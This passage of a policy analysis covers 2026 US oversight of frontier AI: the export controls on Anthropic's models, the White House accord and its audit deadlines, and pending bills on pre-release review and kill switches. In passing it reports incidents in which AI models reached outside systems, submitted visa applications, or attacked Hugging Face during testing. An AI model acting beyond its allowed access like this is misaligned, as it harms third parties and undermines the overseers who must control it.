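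On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos for a set of American organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic would no longer need an export license. In return, the company had promised to watch for security problems and fix them, to tell officials about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models.

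Anthropic's own list of commitments is more detailed:

- It will give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and let them test the safeguards too.
- It will quickly tell the government about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
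- It will work with the government and other developers toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Some of this continues work that Anthropic had done with the government for nearly two years. The first two commitments resemble duties a regulator might attach to a license, but Anthropic's list has no deadlines and no penalty for breaking a promise.

### How an export license became an approval gate

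Governments use export controls to keep sensitive goods, software and know-how out of foreign hands. American rules can also treat sharing technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A machine-tool company can comply because it knows who its customers are, but an online AI service may have millions of users whose nationality it has never checked. Americans therefore also lost access to Anthropic's models under a rule about foreigners, and the company couldn't offer them normally again until officials agreed.

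Since the public already had Fable, the letter worked first as a recall. It then worked as an approval gate, with the government letting the model return after officials reviewed the evidence and the company changed its safeguards and made promises. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

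The government eventually dropped the license requirement, so Anthropic has no continuing license that officials could suspend. But the Commerce Department could send another letter to Anthropic or anyone else, which gives officials some of the leverage that a license would. There is no public rule on what would prompt such a letter.

An export license is also an odd way to make a model safe. A developer that had verified its users' citizenship could have kept serving Americans, including criminals, while shutting out its own foreign employees. If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, the letter three days later would have come too late to stop them from spreading.

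### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on June 26, while Fable was still offline. The company had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone at launch, but at the government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could.

OpenAI said it had shared the partners' participation with the government. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the political risk firm RANE, says the government vetted the partners. The difference matters because officials have much more power if they choose a company's customers than if they only receive a list of them.

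On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI had waited 12 days. No public order required it to comply with the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI defended the limited launch as the best way to work with the administration toward wider access, but said it didn't believe this kind of process should become the long-term default.

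### The August framework

Trump's order allowed 60 days for designing the voluntary review, and that period ended on August 1. On August 3 an unnamed White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss the framework with companies the next day.

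The administration still hadn't published the framework on October 13, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions* for Lawfare, a site on law and national security. Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework itself, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer to the last question affects Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models.

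There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and foreign governments might learn what the agency considers dangerous. But officials could publish the rules while keeping the tests secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, so developers at least know whether the review applies to them.

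The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers assess the evaluations, since they already do classified work for the government and don't depend on developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants published criteria for "trusted partners", because a company that gets a powerful model early can repair its systems before its competitors do.

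### What a statutory license would add

The Romney bill of 2024 is a useful comparison because it would have let officials prohibit the release of a model for specified reasons.

| | Romney bill | Review under Executive Order 14409 | Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those above a published compute threshold, if general-purpose or built for certain dangerous fields | Those above a classified threshold for cyber abilities | Two models named in a private letter |
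| When can officials refuse? | When a model poses insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks | Never, under the order | No published standard |
| Does the developer get reasons? | Yes | The order doesn't require any | Officials gave some, but published no assessment |
| How long can it take? | 90 days | Up to 30 days of access | No limit; it took 18 days |
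| Can the developer appeal? | Yes, through a second review or to the Secretary of Commerce | There is no refusal to appeal | Anthropic negotiated with officials |

Under the informal process, Anthropic got both models back in 18 days, a fifth of the time that the Romney bill would have allowed for a review. But a company can't plan around that if the next case might take six months, and neither can a hospital or software firm that relies on the model. A legal deadline lets them plan, and it also protects a company that officials dislike.

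Going to court would probably have been slow and difficult. The government usually imposes export controls on commercial technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts most decisions under it from the standard rules on public comment and judicial review. A company would mostly have to argue that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. A licensing statute would need clearer standards and better access to the courts to survive a First Amendment challenge.

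### Whether this is licensing in disguise

The Cato Institute called the result "a licensing system in disguise". Cato opposes an FDA for AI but thinks the current arrangement may be worse. A regulator created by Congress would have to publish its reasoning, hear appeals and stay within its legal powers. In Anthropic's case, the government relied on verbal evidence and didn't point to any expert evaluation. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors technological progress, had reached a similar conclusion by June 26. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had really set up an involuntary system of preapproval, and cited both Fable and GPT-5.6.

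A voluntary review can become hard to refuse even if nobody makes a threat. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the newsletter writer hightechir points out that the threshold is classified, so a developer has to take part to learn whether its model is covered. The government also helps choose which companies get early access, which makes taking part commercially valuable. But hightechir also says developers could come to ignore the framework because nothing forces them to use it.

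In its order, the administration calls the framework voluntary and disclaims licensing. The Center for American Progress calls the export controls on Anthropic a stark contradiction of that text. This goes too far legally, because the disclaimer doesn't cover export controls, but the criticism is fair in practice. Two developers changed their plans in June because officials wanted them to, and each gave the public full access only after the government had agreed.

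The evidence is weaker for Cato's argument that companies that skip the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, and for the Center for American Progress's claim that the administration punishes companies that don't comply with its requests. The voluntary framework didn't exist yet when Anthropic released Fable, so the company can't have refused to join it. Anthropic also says it had spent weeks working with officials on the approach behind the order. Its case suggests that cooperating with the government didn't protect a company, which is a different problem from punishing companies that refuse.

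The Center for American Progress acknowledges that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It distrusts this administration partly because the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and was already in a legal fight with the company. It also worries that officials could secretly choose one political party as a "trusted partner" and not the other. Nobody has shown that this happened, but outsiders couldn't easily find out if it did. They also can't tell whether officials have approved each frontier model released since July.

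Critics and companies agree on part of the remedy. Cato wants Congress to limit what officials can do. Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, with a durable and transparent process for government involvement in releases. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosure and court review, and perhaps let Congress override the restriction. RANE warns that limits on releases and exports could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. A statutory license could do the same, although published deadlines would make the delay easier to predict.

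### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Three of them had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

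1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

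Large banks have a similar structure. Their business units manage their own risks, separate staff check those units' work, auditors test the results, and a committee of the board oversees the auditors. This structure is a form of continuing oversight that the June order lacked. It covers the whole company rather than one model version, including models used only internally.

But the accord has no equivalent of government bank examiners, and the auditor reports to the company's own board. None of the four layers requires a company to show the findings to officials or to delay a release because of a bad audit. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it acknowledges that Congress or regulators might eventually turn these measures into law.

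Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

In October the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted a charter and began work. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said the task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The task force also told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). These reports would give officials information that the accord doesn't require companies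 to provide.

### The deadlines of December 3

The accord had no dates. On December 3, officials from the task force met the six companies and agreed on some. The first report of the deadlines, in Semafor, relied on an unnamed administration official, but the White House published them that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists these commitments:

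| Date | What each company has agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

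Companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may have little to measure the controls against at first. They might use the time to help make the standards stricter, but they would then be judging rules they had helped to write. The standards are also internal, so each of the six companies could adopt a different one. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies have promised only to "aim" for the board meeting.

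The published wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also differs from the accord. In September the auditor's job was to assess whether a company's controls worked. In December the White House described an auditor who would "monitor model safety", which could mean anything from reading reports once a year to testing models every week. Anthropic and OpenAI already work with outside evaluators and might argue that these arrangements meet the requirement. The other four companies may have to find an auditor in less than a month.

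The commitments remain voluntary, so a company that missed a deadline would not break any law. The White House could criticize it publicly, or officials could pressure it with export controls, as they did with Anthropic in June. That would use a power meant for exports to enforce a promise about audits, again without published rules on when a company had done enough.

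## Bills of 2026 that would let officials hold back or stop a model

On September 29, 2026, the day six companies signed the White House's voluntary accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have made some oversight compulsory. Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sponsors the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey. He sought unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Republican Ted Cruz of Texas objected, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

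### Warner's two bills

The bill would create an AI Safety Board, give officials access to models 45 days before release, and set standards the government could enforce. Developers would have to report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours in some cases.

The 45 days would let officials examine a model, but the access requirement gives them no veto. After handing over its model and waiting, a developer could release it even if the testers objected, unless the release broke one of the enforceable standards. Those standards would work as an approval gate for any model that failed them if officials could get an order before release. If officials could only impose a fine afterward, a rich company could release the model and pay the fine.

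Warner's earlier bill from July, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act* (2026), would give officials no veto. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The NSA would then share "voluntary" security guidance. The law firm King & Spalding concludes that the bill wouldn't require government approval or compel a developer to fix anything.

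The July bill covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A board of officials and outside experts, some of them from AI companies, would work out what that means in practice. The bill has no compute threshold, so it could cover a dangerous model trained with little computation, but a developer might not know whether the law covered its model until it had tested it.

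The penalty for skipping the NSA's review is at least $100,000 for each day the model is on the market without the guidance, and a court could set a higher figure. The minimum comes to about $36.5 million a year, which a frontier developer could afford. Before suing, the Attorney General must give the developer seven days to correct the violation, which it can do only by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. Officials could therefore get a model off the market if its developer skipped the review, but not if the model did badly in it.

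Both bills would be hard to reconcile with how quickly developers release models. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only 29 days after GPT-5.1. Under a 45-day rule, it would have had to submit GPT-5.2 more than two weeks before GPT-5.1 came out. It might have submitted an unfinished model, making the tests less informative, or delayed the release.

A review before release also comes too late to prevent incidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for more examination of models, both before companies use them internally and before they release them publicly.

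### The draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar

Cruz was negotiating his own bill with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), the draft circulated among AI companies and advocacy groups, but the senators didn't publish it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed aides and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters while the terms were still changing.

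Rozen (2026) reported on September 11, in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, that the negotiators wanted to let the government block the release of models it considered unsafe. This would go further than either of Warner's access requirements. A company whose model was blocked could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against catastrophic risks.

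A duty of care usually matters after someone is hurt, when the victim has to prove that the company was careless. Under this draft, the Secretary of Commerce could ask a developer for proof of reasonable precautions before anything had gone wrong and could send government auditors to test its products, according to Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. Reuters couldn't determine what would count as "reasonable". If the Secretary could block a model merely because the developer's proof was unconvincing, the scheme would come close to licensing for any developer the Secretary chose to question.

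The role of the courts matters just as much, and the negotiators hadn't settled how much power officials would have. If officials could block a model on their own, the company would have to sue while its model stayed off the market. A lawsuit can last longer than a frontier model stays competitive, so many companies would probably negotiate instead, as Anthropic did in June. If officials needed a court order first, they would normally have to show that they were likely to win the case and that waiting would cause irreparable harm. They might struggle to show that for a danger seen only in tests.

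### Disagreements over the Senate draft

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the senators' disagreement over who should test the models as the main fight. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. The laboratories already have experts on nuclear weapons and staff who can handle secrets, while the Commerce Department has the government's specialist AI testers. The main weakness of the Romney bill is that it relies on a company's own results, which Cantwell's approach would avoid.

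Cruz and Cantwell also disagreed somewhat about which dangers the bill should cover. Cruz described it as dealing with catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", while Cantwell also wanted tests for sophisticated cyberattacks. If the final bill covered only the threats Cruz named, it would leave out hacking, the concern behind most of the government's actions in 2026. Officials restricted Anthropic's models in June because of their hacking abilities, and the accidents that alarmed Congress that summer also mainly involved hacking.

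Gold reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna favored much stricter measures than the draft, including certification of new models. Certification would presumably require officials to decide on every new model, whereas the draft would let them choose which models to block.

The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models. Cruz wants federal rules to prevent what he calls a chaotic patchwork of state laws, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The groups behind the September letter asked Congress to let states add stronger rules and wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding standards. A vague duty of care would only partly satisfy the groups, because each developer would be the first to judge which precautions were reasonable.

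Both objections have some merit, but Congress could treat them separately. If the federal government and a state could both block the same model, they might reach opposite decisions, so there is a good case for giving that power only to the federal government. But this doesn't justify ending state rules on incident reports or whistleblowers, which can operate alongside a federal decision about release.

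President Trump objected to any new rules, saying on September 14 that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies. The export controls on Anthropic partly support him, because officials did find a way to restrict a model, though without a published standard. In an August letter, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained about opaque standards and unpredictable oversight (summarized in Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

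### Mandatory NSA review in the House

On September 18, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to give the NSA full access before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The agency would evaluate whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

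Trump's June order covers only cyber abilities and lets developers decline the review, so this bill would be broader and compulsory. Mills describes a duty to submit to the review but no power for the NSA to refuse a release, which puts the bill closer to Warner's July bill than to the Senate draft. If the NSA found something alarming, it would have to persuade the company or ask another agency to use its powers. The Commerce Department might then impose export controls, with the same problems they caused in June.

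### Powers to stop a model already in use

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu and his cosponsors unveiled on July 23, deals with models after release. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Companies would have to build a way to do this in advance. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the bill followed the attack by OpenAI's agents and that officials could also restrict a risky model without shutting it down completely.

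The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy outlined in November, would combine an emergency power to stop a model with continuing federal supervision. That supervision could give officials earlier warning of a problem than the news or a company's own report, which may come too late. The FRONTIER Act also has an emergency power, but would rely mainly on licensed private verifiers to warn officials.

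### Three legal forms of a gate

These proposals, and the older ones, use three different legal forms. They differ most when the evidence is unclear or officials don't act.

| | Permission for every covered model | A waiting period with a power to object | A power to stop a model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The deployment permit in the Responsible Advanced AI Act of 2024 | The Romney bill of 2024, if regulations made developers wait out the 90-day review | The AI Kill Switch Act |
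| Who bears the burden of proof? | The developer has to show that its model is safe enough | Officials have to find grounds for objecting | Officials have to find that there is an emergency |
| What happens if officials do nothing? | The model stays unreleased | The developer can release it when the period ends | The model stays in use |

None of the 2026 bills fits the middle column neatly, because none clearly has both a waiting period and a power to object to a particular model. Warner's bills have the waiting period but don't clearly give officials that power. The Senate draft lets officials object but has no reported waiting period, so they might not see a model until it was already public.

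Suppose tests suggest a one in five chance that a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and better tests would take a year. If the developer must show that this danger is very unlikely, it can't get a permit. If officials may object only when they can show that the danger probably exists, they have to allow the release. An emergency power would be even harder to use, since nobody has tried to make the virus yet. Congress could narrow these differences, for instance by letting officials object whenever they had credible evidence of a severe danger. The developer would then have to answer that evidence, but wouldn't have to prove its model safe against every conceivable worry.

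Officials may also do nothing because they are short of staff or money. In autumn 2025 a funding dispute closed much of the federal government for 43 days. Under a permit system, a shutdown like that could stop every frontier release in the country. Under a 45-day review, if the testers had to stay home, it could use up nearly all the time for testing, and developers could then release their models almost unexamined. A statute could pause the review period during a shutdown, but developers would then have to wait, as they would under a permit system.

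The first two forms matter most for models whose weights a developer plans to publish, because an emergency order can't recall the copies.

### Where the proposals stand

Pressure on Congress rose sharply in September. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a public warning and that senators Hawley and Blumenthal had pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. But by September 29 the negotiations between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said any committee vote "would have to be during a lame duck", the session between the November election and the new Congress. In October Cantwell released her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch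 Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

By December, none of these proposals had passed either chamber:

| Proposal | Strongest power over a particular model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management and Security Act (Warner, Schatz, Kim) | Examine it before release and enforce general standards | Cruz blocked quick passage; Warner promised to keep pushing |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Block its release, subject to a court challenge | Text unpublished; talks stalled in September |
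| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | Evaluate it before release | Introduced in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu) | Shut it down in certain emergencies | Unveiled in July |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Stop it in an emergency | Outline only; bill text unpublished |

Bills that haven't passed by January 2027 will lapse. Democrats, who lead most of these efforts, will then control the House. To pass a bill, they would still need the Senate's agreement and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.
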